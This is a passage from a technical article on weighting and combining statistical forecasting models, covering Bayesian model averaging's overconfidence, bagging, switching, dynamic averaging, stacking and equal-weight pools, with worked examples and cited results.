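Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, looked for the same problem in well-known applications. One was a study by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters, whose model of the US economy is the usual starting point for central banks' models of this type. Smets and Wouters had compared it with eight variants. One variant had a posterior probability of 0.99, but they carried on with their original model, which had a probability of 0.01. Oelrich and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on 1,000 artificial datasets, made by resampling blocks of the original series. In 35% of these datasets, one model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models did so across the datasets.

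The other application was a brain-imaging study of how three regions interact when people hear speech. The posterior probability that the sound signal enters through one particular region alone was 1.00. When Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 subjects, some samples conclusively supported a different region.

They then derived the variance of the log Bayes factor for two regressions that assume the same known error variance σ², when the true error variance is σ*²:

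Var(log Bayes factor) = (σ*²/σ²) × ‖μ̂₁ − μ̂₂‖²/σ² + ½(σ*²/σ²)² × ‖H₁ − H₂‖².

Here μ̂₁ and μ̂₂ are the models' closest approximations to the true means, so the first term is large when these approximations differ greatly. H₁ and H₂ are the matrices that turn the data into each model's fitted values, and ‖H₁ − H₂‖² measures the flexibility that the models don't share. Both terms also increase when the models' assumed noise level is too low.

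The means of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) differ by 1 at each of n observations, and neither model has parameters to estimate. The formula therefore gives the log odds a variance of n, which matches the table. If the true variance of the data were 4 instead of 1, the standard deviation of the log odds after 100 observations would be 20 instead of 10, and the chance of odds above 99 to 1 in favor of N(4, 1) would rise from 7% to 23%.

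Oelrich and colleagues show that BMA weights are unstable when the candidates are a few very different models. They see less danger in a dense set of overlapping models, such as regressions with many predictors in common. This conflicts with the advice statisticians often give, and Yao gives for stacking, to choose candidates that differ widely so as to cover more of the possibilities.

Another remedy is to replace the separate models with a continuous range. In the coin example, an analyst who treated the bias as an unknown parameter would find that the coin is fair. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2024), a blog post about the paper of the same name, observes that statisticians are usually content with ordinary Bayesian inference for continuous parameters. But an analyst can often treat the same problem either as a choice between models or as a continuous parameter,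 and the post concludes that no theory yet covers both.

### Bagged posteriors

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, propose a simpler way to stabilise the weights, called bagging. The analyst calculates the posterior model probabilities on many random resamples of the data and averages them. About 100 resamples are usually enough. Biologists had already tried this method on evolutionary trees, and Huggins and Miller supplied the theory for choosing between models.

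They proved that when two equally wrong models make different forecasts, the ordinary weight tends to 0 or 1, each with probability one half. If each resample is as large as the original dataset, the bagged weight is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the resamples' share of the data shrinks slowly enough as the dataset grows, the bagged weight tends to one half. Bagging also helps when one model is better. If the expected log odds are two standard deviations above zero, the ordinary weights overwhelmingly favour the worse model in about one dataset in 50. The bagged weight of the better model falls below 0.1 in only about seven datasets in 100,000.

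Huggins and Miller tested bagging on genetic data from 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how the sequences evolve. For each model they found the set of trees that contained 99% of the posterior probability. With ordinary posteriors, the simplest model's set shared almost no trees with the other models' sets. With bagging, every pair of sets overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%. Bagging spreads the probability over more trees, which would produce some overlap by itself, so they also compared the bagged results with the ordinary posterior of the most flexible DNA model. All but one of the bagged posteriors gave substantial probability to the two trees that model favoured.

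The method requires about 100 times as many model fits, although they can run in parallel, and it makes the weights somewhat too cautious when one of the models is true. The theory also covers only independent observations, which excludes most economic forecasting.

Bagging also doesn't optimize the combination of models. With 100 observations from N(3.4, 1) that have an average of 3.4 and a sample variance of 1, the ordinary weight of N(3, 1) is 0.99995. By default, Huggins and Miller draw n^0.95 observations for each resample, or 79 in this case, which lowers the weight to about 0.81. That is closer to 0.62, the weight in the best pool, but with 1,000 such observations the bagged weight would be 0.996.

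## Why can the model that forecasts best now have little weight?

In the N(3.4, 1) example, the weights went wrong because every candidate was false. But a model can be true, already forecast better than its rivals, and still have almost no weight. A BMA weight depends on the total log score a model has accumulated since the first observation, while the forecaster wants to predict the next one well. The total can mislead if the best model was slow to learn, if the process behind the data has changed, or if much of the score comes from forecasts that nobody needs.

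### A true model with a poor record

Lotfi and colleagues built an example of slow learning from a curve made of sine and cosine waves:

f(x) = Σ_d [a_d sin(dx) + b_d cos(dx)], with d running from 1 to D.

They set D to 9 and drew the coefficients from normal distributions with standard deviation 1/d², so the faster waves tend to be smaller. They then generated 100 observations with a noise standard deviation of 0.1. One candidate model has nine terms, with 18 coefficients, and includes the true curve. The other has three terms and doesn't include it. Both have a standard normal prior on every coefficient.

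The nine-term model, which is the true one, forecasts better than the three-term model once it has about 50 observations to learn from. But at 100 observations its log marginal likelihood is 28.9, against 53.8 for the three-term model, so with equal prior probabilities BMA gives it a weight of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. The three-term model has the higher marginal likelihood until there are 297 observations. Between the 100th observation and the 297th, the nine-term model makes up the 24.9 log units by forecasting better by an average of about 0.13 log units per observation, and a forecaster who uses the BMA weights misses nearly all of that gain.

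The log marginal likelihood is the area under a model's learning curve, which plots the log score of each successive forecast. A forecaster cares about the most recent scores, but the area also includes the early ones, when the smaller model did better. The conditional marginal likelihood leaves out the early forecasts, and it strongly favours the nine-term model when the first 85 observations are used as training data.

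A similar lag occurs in the earlier example with one unknown mean. Suppose the true mean is 0.3. Model 0 fixes the mean at 0, so its expected loss stays at 0.045 per observation. Model 1 estimates the mean, so its expected loss shrinks roughly as 1/(2n). The table shows how many observations model 1 needs to forecast better than model 0, and how many it needs for its expected log marginal likelihood to overtake model 0's.

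| Prior standard deviation τ | Observations until model 1 forecasts better | Observations until its marginal likelihood is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 28 |
| 100 | 11 | 147 |

A very wide prior makes the lag much longer, but a reasonable prior doesn't remove it.

Learning curves cross in larger models too. Lotfi and colleagues compared neural networks for classifying small photographs. DenseNet121 and GoogLeNet learned faster than ResNet-18 and VGG19 but ranked below them when there was more data.

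### Catching up

In *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008) call this lag the catch-up phenomenon. They illustrate it with two models that forecast Oscar Wilde's novel *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. A first-order Markov chain bases each forecast on the previous character only, and a second-order chain uses the previous two. Even with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, the first-order chain has 702 free probabilities to learn and the second-order chain has 18,954.

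Log scores here are in bits (base-2 logarithms). The first-order chain forecast better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of about 40,000 bits. After that the second-order chain forecast better, by an average of 0.19 bits per character, but its total score only caught up at about character 310,000. For the 210,000 characters in between, the BMA forecast was in effect that of the first-order chain, which was now the worse model.

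This is compatible with a guarantee that BMA does have. BMA's probability for a whole sequence is an average of the models' probabilities, so it is at least as large as any one model's probability times that model's prior weight:

log p_BMA(y) ≥ log p(y | Mₖ) + log p(Mₖ).

BMA therefore finishes at most one bit behind the better of two equally likely models. But a forecaster who used the first-order chain for the first 100,000 characters and the second-order chain afterwards would have finished 40,000 bits ahead of either chain alone.

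The remedy is to put the prior on plans for switching between models, where BMA puts it on the models themselves. A plan s says which model to start with, when to switch and to which model. If q_s(y) is the probability that plan s gives to the data and π(s) is its prior probability, the switch distribution is

p_switch(y) = Σ_s π(s) q_s(y).

The switch distribution is still a Bayesian average, but over plans instead of models, so the same inequality applies. Suppose the prior gives a probability of 1/4 to there being exactly one switch, picks each of the two models in the plan with probability 1/2, and gives a switch after t characters the probability 1/[t(t + 1)]. The plan to change chains at character 100,000 then has a prior probability of about 2⁻³⁷. So the switch distribution can do at most about 37 bits worse than that plan, which is tiny compared with the gain of 40,000 bits. On the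 novel, its forecasts began to resemble those of the second-order chain almost as soon as that chain became the better one.

There are far too many plans to list, but van Erven and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time grows only with the number of models times the number of observations. It is less suited to regressions with dozens of possible predictors, because these involve an enormous number of models.

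### Is the prior to blame?

Anyone who believed the BMA priors would have thought this outcome very unlikely. If the data came from the BMA distribution, the expected ratio of a rival's probability to BMA's would be at most 1, so the chance of a rival beating BMA by k bits or more would be at most 2⁻ᵏ. For the novel, this bound is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰. Since a rival did win by that much, either the models or the priors were wrong.

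Van Erven and colleagues showed the result to some Bayesians, who called it "garbage in, garbage out" and said the right response was to find better models and priors and then use BMA as usual. Van Erven and colleagues agree that one should use better models if one has them. A Markov chain over letters, for example, is clearly a wrong model of how Wilde wrote. But they doubt that correct priors are obtainable in practice, and argue that a forecaster with limited time should get as much as possible out of the imperfect models available.

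The Fourier experiment partly supports the Bayesians. The prior on the ninth pair of coefficients had a standard deviation of 1, but the true values came from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1/81. Lotfi and colleagues also tried the nine-term model with a prior that shrinks at the correct rate. It forecast well with both small and large samples and had the highest marginal likelihood. However, they knew the correct rate only because they had generated the coefficients themselves. With the novel, van Erven and colleagues saw the same lag under other common priors. A better prior is the more attractive solution when there are grounds for choosing one. Otherwise, switching seems worth using because it has so little downside.

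Van Erven and colleagues cite a proof that, in some settings, BMA's total loss compared with switching can be made arbitrarily large even when the true model is among the candidates. The proof chooses a truth that a simpler candidate almost matches, so the simpler model keeps its larger weight for a very long time.

### Finding the true model or forecasting well

The lag is connected to an old dispute over whether to choose models by AIC or BIC. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, starts from two well-known facts. BIC is consistent, meaning that if the true model is on the list, the probability of choosing it tends to 1 as the data accumulate. AIC is not consistent, but it is minimax-rate optimal for estimating a regression, meaning that its worst-case expected error shrinks as fast as any method's can.

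The unknown-mean example shows why the two aims conflict. With 10,000 observations, AIC selects the model that estimates the mean if the sample average is more than 1.41 standard errors from 0, while BIC does so only beyond 3.03. If the true mean is exactly 0, AIC includes the unnecessary parameter in about 16% of datasets, however large the sample. BIC includes it in 0.2%, and that share falls towards zero as the sample grows.

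Now suppose the true mean is 0.02, or two standard errors. Compared with knowing the mean, estimating it lowers the expected log score by 0.00005 per observation and ignoring it lowers the score by 0.0002, so the larger model forecasts better. Yet BIC rejects the larger model in 85% of datasets, compared with 28% for AIC. With more data, BIC will select the larger model when the mean is 0.02, but it will still tend to reject that model for some smaller mean worth estimating. BIC's worst-case loss exceeds AIC's by a factor that grows like log n, and since BIC approximates the marginal likelihood, Bayes factors have the same weakness.

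Yang proved that no method of choosing a model can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) summarises the result as applying to model averaging too. Van Erven and colleagues nevertheless describe the switch distribution as consistent and optimal under broad conditions. They suspect, but have not proved, that the two results are compatible because each uses a different measure of loss. Yang considers the loss at a given sample size and lets the worst-case truth differ from one size to the next, while they fix the truth and add up the losses from the first forecast to the last.

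According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, a selection rule based on switching is consistent and comes within a factor of order log log n of the optimal rate. Ignoring constants, that factor is 2.6 for a million observations, compared with 13.8 for log n. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) instead uses the data to judge whether the true model is on the list, and applies BIC if so and AIC if not.

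The theory concerns worst cases in large samples, so it doesn't imply that AIC will forecast better on a given dataset. In Hansen's interest-rate data, the small models that BIC chose gave better forecasts.

### When the best model changes

In these examples the process behind the data stayed the same, so the best model would eventually gain the most weight. If the process changes, a model that has stopped working can keep a high weight for years because of its past record. Suppose one model's log score is higher by 0.1 per period for 200 periods, after which the other's is higher by 0.1. The log odds in favor of the first model rise to 20 and then take another 200 periods to return to zero.

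Dynamic model averaging, which Raftery, Kárný and Ettler introduced in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, deals with this by discounting old evidence. Before each new observation, the forecaster raises every model's weight to a power α slightly below 1 and rescales the results to sum to one:

new weightₖ = weightₖ^α / Σⱼ weightⱼ^α.

This moves the weights towards equality. With α = 0.95, weights of 0.90 and 0.10 become 0.89 and 0.11. Then the observation arrives and the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' theorem as usual. (Raftery and colleagues also add a tiny constant so that no weight can get stuck at zero.) If the models start with equal weights, repeating these steps gives

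log odds after n periods = Σₜ αⁿ⁻ᵗ × (difference in log score at time t).

With α = 1 this is ordinary BMA. Otherwise each log score counts for less as it ages. For the two models above, the choice of α has these effects:

| α | Share of evidence remaining after 40 periods | Weight of the better model just before the change | Periods until the other model has the larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
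| 1 | 1 | Above 0.999999 | 201 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.9998 | 63 |
| 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 14 |

The drawback is that the weights never stop fluctuating. In the earlier comparison of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1), the chance that the worse model has the larger weight falls towards zero under ordinary BMA, but it stays at about 8% with α = 0.99 and about 27% with α = 0.95.

Dynamic averaging resembles the switch distribution, but the switch distribution is for a stable process that the models learn at different speeds. It allows for a last switch, after which one model stays in use, whereas dynamic averaging assumes that the best model can always change again. Dynamic averaging also lets each model's coefficients drift, using a second discount factor, λ, to reduce the influence of old data on the estimates.

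### What discounting achieved

Raftery and colleagues developed the method for a cold rolling mill, a machine that squeezes metal strip to a required thickness. They wanted to forecast the thickness of the strip as it left the rollers, which the mill's instruments measured only 24 samples later. The data came from about 750 metres of strip, with one sample every 4 centimetres, and the tolerance was 10 microns. They set both α and λ to 0.99. They first averaged three models that engineers already used, then 17 models covering all combinations of the inputs.

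| Forecast | Mean squared error, samples 26–200 | Errors above 10 microns, samples 26–200 | Mean squared error, samples 201–19,058 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three existing models | 77.5 | 46 | 20.7 |
| Dynamic average of 3 models | 76.1 | 45 | 20.7 |
| Dynamic average of 17 models | 68.9 | 42 | 20.6 |

The gain occurs only at the start of the strip, when control is hardest. Raftery and colleagues think it arose because the average could rely on simple models until there was enough data for the complex ones. If so, it is a case of slow learning more than of change. They compared the method only with single models, not with ordinary BMA, so it is unclear how much discounting the weights contributed.

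They also ran simulations in which they knew the true model. When that model changed partway through, the method ranked the right model first 69% of the time before the change and 65% after it. But even when the true model never changed, the method ranked it first only 73% of the time, although most of the weight on other models went to larger ones that contained it.

*Forecasting Equity Premia using Bayesian Dynamic Model Averaging* (Beckmann and Schüssler, 2014) compares its forecasts of monthly S&P 500 returns from 1947 to 2012 directly with those of BMA. It combines 36,855 models, built from 12 of the predictors that Welch and Goyal had studied and from different assumptions about how fast the coefficients and the volatility change. It averages over six values of α between 0 and 1, rather than fixing α in advance, and weights each value by how well it has worked so far.

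| Method | Total log score |
|---|---|
| α inferred from the data | 1402 |
| α = 1 (BMA weights) | 1404 |
| α = 0 (equal weights) | 1366 |
| α inferred, volatility held constant | 1274 |
| No predictors, changing volatility | 1406 |

Discounting the weights gained nothing here. The best-supported discount factors were 0.99 and 1, which are too close to BMA to make much difference. Allowing the volatility to change gained 128 log units, or 0.16 a month, so conditions were certainly not stable. But each model could handle that change internally, without any shift of weight between predictors. Dynamic averaging is likely to help more when the individual models are less able to adapt.

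### Scored on the wrong forecasts

A marginal likelihood scores a model's one-step-ahead forecasts of all its variables. But a central bank may want to forecast inflation two years ahead, and an investor may care mainly about the risk of a crash. If one of the candidate models is true, this difference hardly matters in the long run, because the true model has the best expected score for every variable and horizon. If all the candidates are false, the model with the best score on the whole dataset may not be the best at the particular forecast someone needs.

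The problem is most obvious in vector autoregressions, which forecast several variables together from the past values of all of them. Economists often build one in order to forecast a single variable, such as inflation, and include the others only because they might help. At each date, the log score splits into two parts:

log p(inflation, others) = log p(inflation) + log p(others | inflation).

A model can gain weight through the second part alone, by describing interest rates or the money supply well, while its inflation forecasts stay the same or get worse.

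Comparing models with different sets of variables is also a problem, because their marginal likelihoods are densities of different data. Suppose only one of two models includes money growth. Recording money growth as 2 (per cent) instead of 0.02 divides its density by 100, which lowers that model's log marginal likelihood by 4.6 per observation. Over 100 quarters, the change of units would shift the log odds by 460 without changing the inflation forecasts.

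The solution of Andersson and Karlsson (2007), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination for VAR Models*, is to score only the target. They estimate each model on the first n observations, then measure how well it forecasts the target variable z in the remaining ones, up to time T. With forecasts made h periods ahead, the weights are

weightₖ ∝ p(Mₖ) × p(zₙ₊ₕ | data to n, Mₖ) × … × p(z_T | data to T − h, Mₖ).

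The other variables still help to produce the forecasts but are no longer scored themselves. The densities have no formula when the forecast is more than one period ahead, so Andersson and Karlsson draw many parameter values from the posterior, calculate the density under each, and average these densities. They accept that the resulting weights are not strictly posterior probabilities.

They tested the method on US economic growth, with 18 other series such as consumption, share prices and claims for unemployment benefit. Each model combined growth with up to three of these series, which gave 988 models. They compared the forecasts, which covered 2000 to mid-2007, with those from an autoregression, which uses only past growth. The weights came from forecasts one quarter ahead.

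| Quarters ahead | Typical error of the combination | Autoregression's error relative to this | Top-weighted model's error relative to this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 1.23 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 1.23 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1.36 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The combination was clearly better for the first three quarters, but the simple autoregression was more accurate from the fifth quarter. By then no method was much use, since typical errors were larger than the standard deviation of growth, 1.15. There were at most 30 forecasts at each horizon, so the small differences in the lower rows mean little. The results show that Andersson and Karlsson's weights are workable, but they did not include weights based on the full marginal likelihood, so we can't tell how much the change of target improved them.

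### Matching the horizon

Someone forecasting two years ahead would naturally score the models on their two-year-ahead forecasts, because small differences between models can matter much more at that distance. If 90% of a deviation from the average persists each quarter in one autoregression and 80% in another, their forecasts for the next quarter are close. After eight quarters, however, 43% of the deviation remains in the first model's forecast and only 17% in the second's.

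But distant forecasts are also much less precise, so they are poor at distinguishing between models. Andersson and Karlsson show this with simulated data in which one extra variable helps to forecast the target and several others don't. With 70 observations for scoring, models containing the useful variable had a combined weight of 0.92 when scored on forecasts one period ahead. Their combined weight was 0.28 when scored on forecasts eight periods ahead, little more than the prior probability of about 0.2. Scoring forecasts one to four periods ahead together gave 0.79.

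These simulations put long-horizon scoring at some disadvantage, because the true model was always among the candidates and one-step scores are then a good way to find it. When all the models are false, a forecaster interested in longer horizons has to choose between one-step scores, which are precise but measure accuracy at the wrong horizon, and long-horizon scores, which are relevant but noisy. Scoring models on a mixture of horizons seems a sensible compromise, and Andersson and Karlsson suggest that it may be more robust.

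### Matching the loss

Even with the right variable and horizon, the log score may not measure what the forecaster stands to lose. Beckmann and Schüssler calculated the certainty-equivalent return for an investor following each method, which is the risk-free return the investor would have found equally attractive. The method with the smallest squared errors, an equal-weighted average of one-predictor regressions with constant volatility, gave 6.91% a year. Dynamic averaging had larger squared errors than the plain historical average, but gave 9.33% because its forecasts indicated when shares were risky. BMA weights gave 8.47%, despite a slightly better log score. Most of the advantage of dynamic averaging over forecasts without predictors came from two short episodes, in 1973–75 and 2008–09, so it may not recur.

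Banks often need to forecast value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed with only a small stated probability, such as 1%. The ordinary log score counts a calm day as much as a crash. Gatarek, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2013) replace it with a censored score in *Censored Posterior and Predictive Likelihood in Bayesian Left-Tail Prediction*. If the return falls in the left tail, for example the worst 20% of days, a model's score is the log of its density at that return, as usual. On any other day, its score is the log of the probability it assigned to the return staying out of the tail. Two models that differ only in how they spread probability outside the tail therefore get the same score.

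Gatarek and colleagues used this score both to estimate the models and to weight them. They then checked how often returns fell below the forecast 1%, 2% and so on up to 10% thresholds. In simulated data, the typical gap between the actual and the intended frequency dropped from 13.38 percentage points to 4.66. That comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the ordinary weights it replaced did worse than any of the four candidate models on its own. Those weights came from the conditional marginal likelihood, and Gatarek and colleagues suspect that 250 training observations were too few. The true model, estimated in the ordinary way, had a gap of 3.34 points.

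With real S&P 500 returns from 2007 to 2011 and 80 models, the gap fell from 4.04 to 3.62. Censoring only the estimation reduced it to 3.99, and censoring only the weights reduced it to 3.68. Most of the modest improvement therefore came from basing the weights on the part of the forecast that mattered.

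## What other weights can a forecaster use?

Scoring models on the right variable, horizon or part of the distribution makes the weights more relevant, but each model is still scored separately. The accuracy of a combined forecast also depends on how the models' errors offset each other, as the errors of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) did. Stacking accounts for this by scoring whole combinations.

### Stacking step by step

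David Wolpert introduced stacking in 1992 for point forecasts, and Yao and colleagues extended it to predictive distributions. For each observation yᵢ and each model, the analyst calculates the density that the model gives to yᵢ after learning from all the other observations, written y₋ᵢ. The score of a linear pool with weights w is then

L(w) = Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ).

The stacking weights are the non-negative weights, adding up to one, that maximise L(w). The analyst then fits each model to all the data and averages the forecasts with these weights.

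For the coin with seven heads in ten tosses, model A gives every held-out toss a probability of 1/2. Model B gives 7/11 to a held-out head and 3/11 to a held-out tail. If w is the weight of B, the score is

L(w) = 7 log(1/2 + 3w/22) + 3 log(1/2 − 5w/22).

The summed leave-one-out log score is −6.93 for A alone and −7.06 for B alone. Stacking chooses the weight on B that maximizes this score, w = 0.44, which gives −6.81. BMA also gives B a weight of 0.44, but that is a coincidence. With 70 heads in 100 tosses, BMA gives B 0.998 and stacking gives it 0.95.

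The maximum is easy to find because L is concave. If an analyst averages two sets of weights, the pool's density for each observation is the average of the two original densities. The log of an average is never less than the average of the logs, so the averaged weights score at least as well as the two sets do on average. The score therefore has no separate local peaks, and a standard hill-climbing routine will reach the best value. At that point, every model with a positive weight satisfies

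(1/n) Σᵢ p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ) / pool density of yᵢ = 1,

and for models with zero weight the left-hand side is at most 1. This extends the earlier condition for two models to any number.

Exact leave-one-out scores require fitting each model n times. Yao and colleagues avoid this by fitting each model once and drawing parameter values from the posterior. They give extra weight to draws that fit yᵢ badly, which approximates the posterior without yᵢ. A few draws can get very large weights, so Yao and colleagues smooth the largest weights with a Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values. If the approximation still looks unreliable for some observation, they refit the model without it.

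### Time series

For a time series, leaving out one observation at a time tests how well a model fills gaps rather than how well it forecasts. Suppose a series moves each day by a random step with a variance of 1. A forecaster who knows only the past can predict tomorrow's value with an error variance of 1. If the analyst instead removes one day from a complete record, the model can also use the following day, and the error variance falls to 0.5.

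The optimal prediction pools of Geweke and Amisano avoid this by using only forecasts that a model could have made at the time:

L(w) = Σₜ log Σₖ wₖ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, Mₖ).

The calculation is otherwise the same, and the score is still concave. The product of each model's densities is its marginal likelihood, so BMA and an optimal pool can use the same forecasting record. BMA multiplies each model's densities over time and then compares the products, whereas the pool averages the densities across models at each date and then multiplies those averages over time.

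The two kinds of held-out score can give different weights even when the order of the data carries no information. For the ten coin tosses in the order shown earlier, the optimal pool gives B a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.44 from leave-one-out stacking, because B had little data for its first forecasts. *Bayesian Ensembling* (Waxman, Llorente and Djurić, 2025) describes a version for time series that drops an initial training period from the sum, as the conditional marginal likelihood does.

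### Pseudo-BMA

A simpler alternative keeps the form of BMA but replaces the marginal likelihood with the product of the leave-one-out densities. Seymour Geisser and William Eddy proposed comparing models in this way in 1979. Let zₖᵢ stand for log p(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ). The pseudo-BMA weights are

wₖ = exp(Σᵢ zₖᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Σᵢ zⱼᵢ).

Every score now comes from a nearly fully trained model, so wide priors and slow learning distort the weights much less. But the weights still grow exponentially with the difference in total score. In the N(3.4, 1) example, where the models have no parameters to estimate, these weights are identical to the BMA weights.

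Yao and colleagues therefore propose pseudo-BMA+, which allows for the chance variation in the scores. The analyst draws random shares α₁, …, αₙ that add up to one, with every possible set of shares equally likely, and calculates

wₖ(α) = exp(n Σᵢ αᵢ zₖᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(n Σᵢ αᵢ zⱼᵢ).

The final weight is the average of wₖ(α) over many draws. This resembles the bagged posteriors described earlier, except that the analyst resamples the scores and doesn't have to refit the models. For the coin, the methods give model B these weights:

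| Method | 7 heads in 10 tosses | 70 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | 0.44 | 0.998 |
| Pseudo-BMA | 0.47 | 0.999 |
| Pseudo-BMA+ | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| Stacking | 0.44 | 0.95 |

Like BMA, pseudo-BMA+ still settles on one model eventually if one has a better expected score.

### Regressions with 15 predictors

Yao and colleagues compared these methods in simulated regressions. The outcome was the sum of 15 weak effects plus noise with a variance of 1. The coefficients ranged from about 0.11 to 0.76, and the predictors together explained four fifths of the outcome's variance. Sample sizes ran from 5 to 200 observations, and each result is an average over 100 simulations.

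One experiment used the 15 single-predictor models described earlier. Stacking gave the best forecasts, apparently even in small samples. Pseudo-BMA+ did better than pseudo-BMA, which performed about as well as BMA.

In the other experiment, the candidate models used the first predictor, the first two, and so on up to all 15, so the largest model was the true one. With enough data, nearly all the methods gave that model almost all the weight, but BMA did not, and its forecasts were much worse. Yao and colleagues blame the N(0, 10) priors on the coefficients, which are far wider than the true values.

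The priors certainly penalize the true model. With 200 observations, and assuming a standard deviation of 10, including the last predictor adds a penalty of about 5.0 log units and improves the fit by only 1.8 on average. But leaving out that predictor reduces forecast accuracy by only about 0.006 per observation, so the penalty doesn't seem large enough to explain a big gap in accuracy at that sample size. BMA should also converge on the true model eventually, since that model is on the list.

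Waxman and colleagues repeated both experiments, but first used 1,000 observations to tune the priors by maximising the marginal likelihood. They then made 5,000 forecasts, updating the weights after each one. With single-predictor models, stacking did far better than BMA. With nested models, BMA did very well and stacking did almost as well. These results fit the explanation based on priors, but the samples were also much larger.

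The result for small samples is less certain. Vassend (2026), in *A Divergence-Based Method for Weighting and Averaging Model Predictions*, repeated the single-predictor experiment and found that pseudo-BMA+ beat stacking with fewer than 100 observations. The stacking scores closely matched the original ones, but pseudo-BMA+ did much better than Yao and colleagues had reported, and Vassend couldn't find the reason.

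Yao and colleagues themselves found stacking unstable in very small samples with nested models. Their approximation to the leave-one-out scores was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter, and the scores vary more in small samples.

A forecaster can also fit a mixture model, which estimates the weights and the models' parameters together. In another simulation, with three single-predictor regressions and between 4 and 50 observations, the mixture gave worse forecasts than both stacking and pseudo-BMA+ and took about 30 times as long to run. It had too many parameters for so little data. Stacking is less flexible because it fits each model separately, which helps when there are so few observations.

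### What a stacking weight means

A stacking weight is not the probability that a model is true, and it doesn't even rank the models by quality. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely, and three models give them these probabilities:

| Model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Model A is the best single model by the log score, and BMA eventually gives it all the weight. But a pool with 58.3% on B and 41.7% on C gives each outcome a probability of one third. With enough data, stacking therefore drops A and puts all the weight on B and C, even though each forecasts very badly on its own.

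If the analyst removes B from the list, the best pool puts everything on A, and C's weight falls from 0.417 to 0. Geweke and Amisano proved that a model with a positive weight can lose it when another model leaves the pool. A stacking weight therefore has meaning only relative to the list of candidates. An analyst who wants to know whether C is a plausible account of the process needs a different measure.

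The weights can also vary with the inputs x. In Bayesian hierarchical stacking, the forecast is Σₖ wₖ(x) p(y | x, Mₖ), and a prior keeps the weights from varying too freely. *Probabilistic Stellar Mass and Radius Estimation with Bayesian Hierarchical Stacking* (Lamirel, Moya and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to combine three models that estimate the masses and radii of stars from measurements such as temperature and brightness. On stars held back from the fitting, the average error was 3.5% for mass and 2.1% for radius, lower than with standard machine-learning methods.

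### Why equal weights are hard to beat

The simplest pool gives every model the same weight. Economists have long found that such pools often forecast better than pools with carefully estimated weights, and call this the forecast combination puzzle. The usual explanation is that equal weights, though rarely the best possible, avoid the error that comes from estimating weights.

If the models have no parameters to estimate and the best weights on all K models are positive, estimating stacking weights from n observations lowers the expected log score by about (K − 1)/(2n) per forecast, the same as estimating any other K − 1 parameters. With N(3, 1) and N(4, 1), the best weight on N(3, 1) is 0.62, and using 0.5 instead lowers the expected log score by only about 0.005. Stacking these two models therefore takes about 100 observations to do better than equal weights. Even then, the standard error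 of the estimated weight is about 0.12.

Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, give the corresponding formula for point forecasts. They assume that m unbiased forecasters each add some noise to the best possible forecast. Let V_equal be the variance of the combined noise with equal weights, V_best the variance with the best weights, and σ² the variance of what nobody could have predicted. If the analyst estimates the weights by regression from T past periods, the expected squared error with equal weights minus that with estimated weights is

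(V_equal − V_best) − (σ² + V_best)(m − 1)/T.

The estimated weights are better when the value is positive. Suppose σ² is 1 and two forecasters have independent noise with variances of 0.5 and 1. V_equal is then 0.375 and V_best is 0.333, so estimated weights are better after 32 periods. With five forecasters of each kind, V_equal is 0.075 and V_best is 0.067. The possible gain is smaller and the analyst has to estimate nine weights, which takes 1,152 periods, or 288 years of quarterly data, to be worthwhile.

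The first term can be large if some forecasters are much better than others or if their errors offset each other. But professional forecasters tend to be about equally accurate and to make similar errors. Elliott and Liao compared equal and estimated weights on US growth forecasts from thousands of groups of three forecasters, and equal weights did better in about half of the groups. Equal weights are exactly optimal if every forecaster's noise has the same covariance with the group's summed noise.

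They also studied the case in which equal weights lose the most, assuming equally accurate forecasters with no negative correlations between their noise. Even then, the best combination drops some forecasters and weights the rest equally, so an analyst may only need to decide whom to leave out.

Besides estimation error, a regression has the problem that the best weights may change over time. It then estimates their average over the past, which may not suit the next forecast. Using only recent data helps but makes the estimates noisier.

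### What weather forecasters call BMA

Some evidence that seems to support BMA comes from a different method with the same name. Weather centres run their models several times from slightly different starting conditions, and the resulting forecasts usually vary too little to reflect the real uncertainty. Raftery, Gneiting and colleagues (2005), in *Using Bayesian Model Averaging to Calibrate Forecast Ensembles*, corrected each forecast for bias, put a probability distribution around it and took a weighted average of these distributions.

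Fraley, Raftery and Gneiting explain in *Calibrating Multimodel Forecast Ensembles with Exchangeable and Missing Members Using Bayesian Model Averaging* that the weights reflect the relative skill of the individual forecasts over a training period. The analyst fits them to recent forecasts and outcomes instead of deriving them from marginal likelihoods, so the method is closer to an optimal pool. Its success therefore provides little evidence of how well marginal likelihoods work as weights.

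### Updating the weights after each observation

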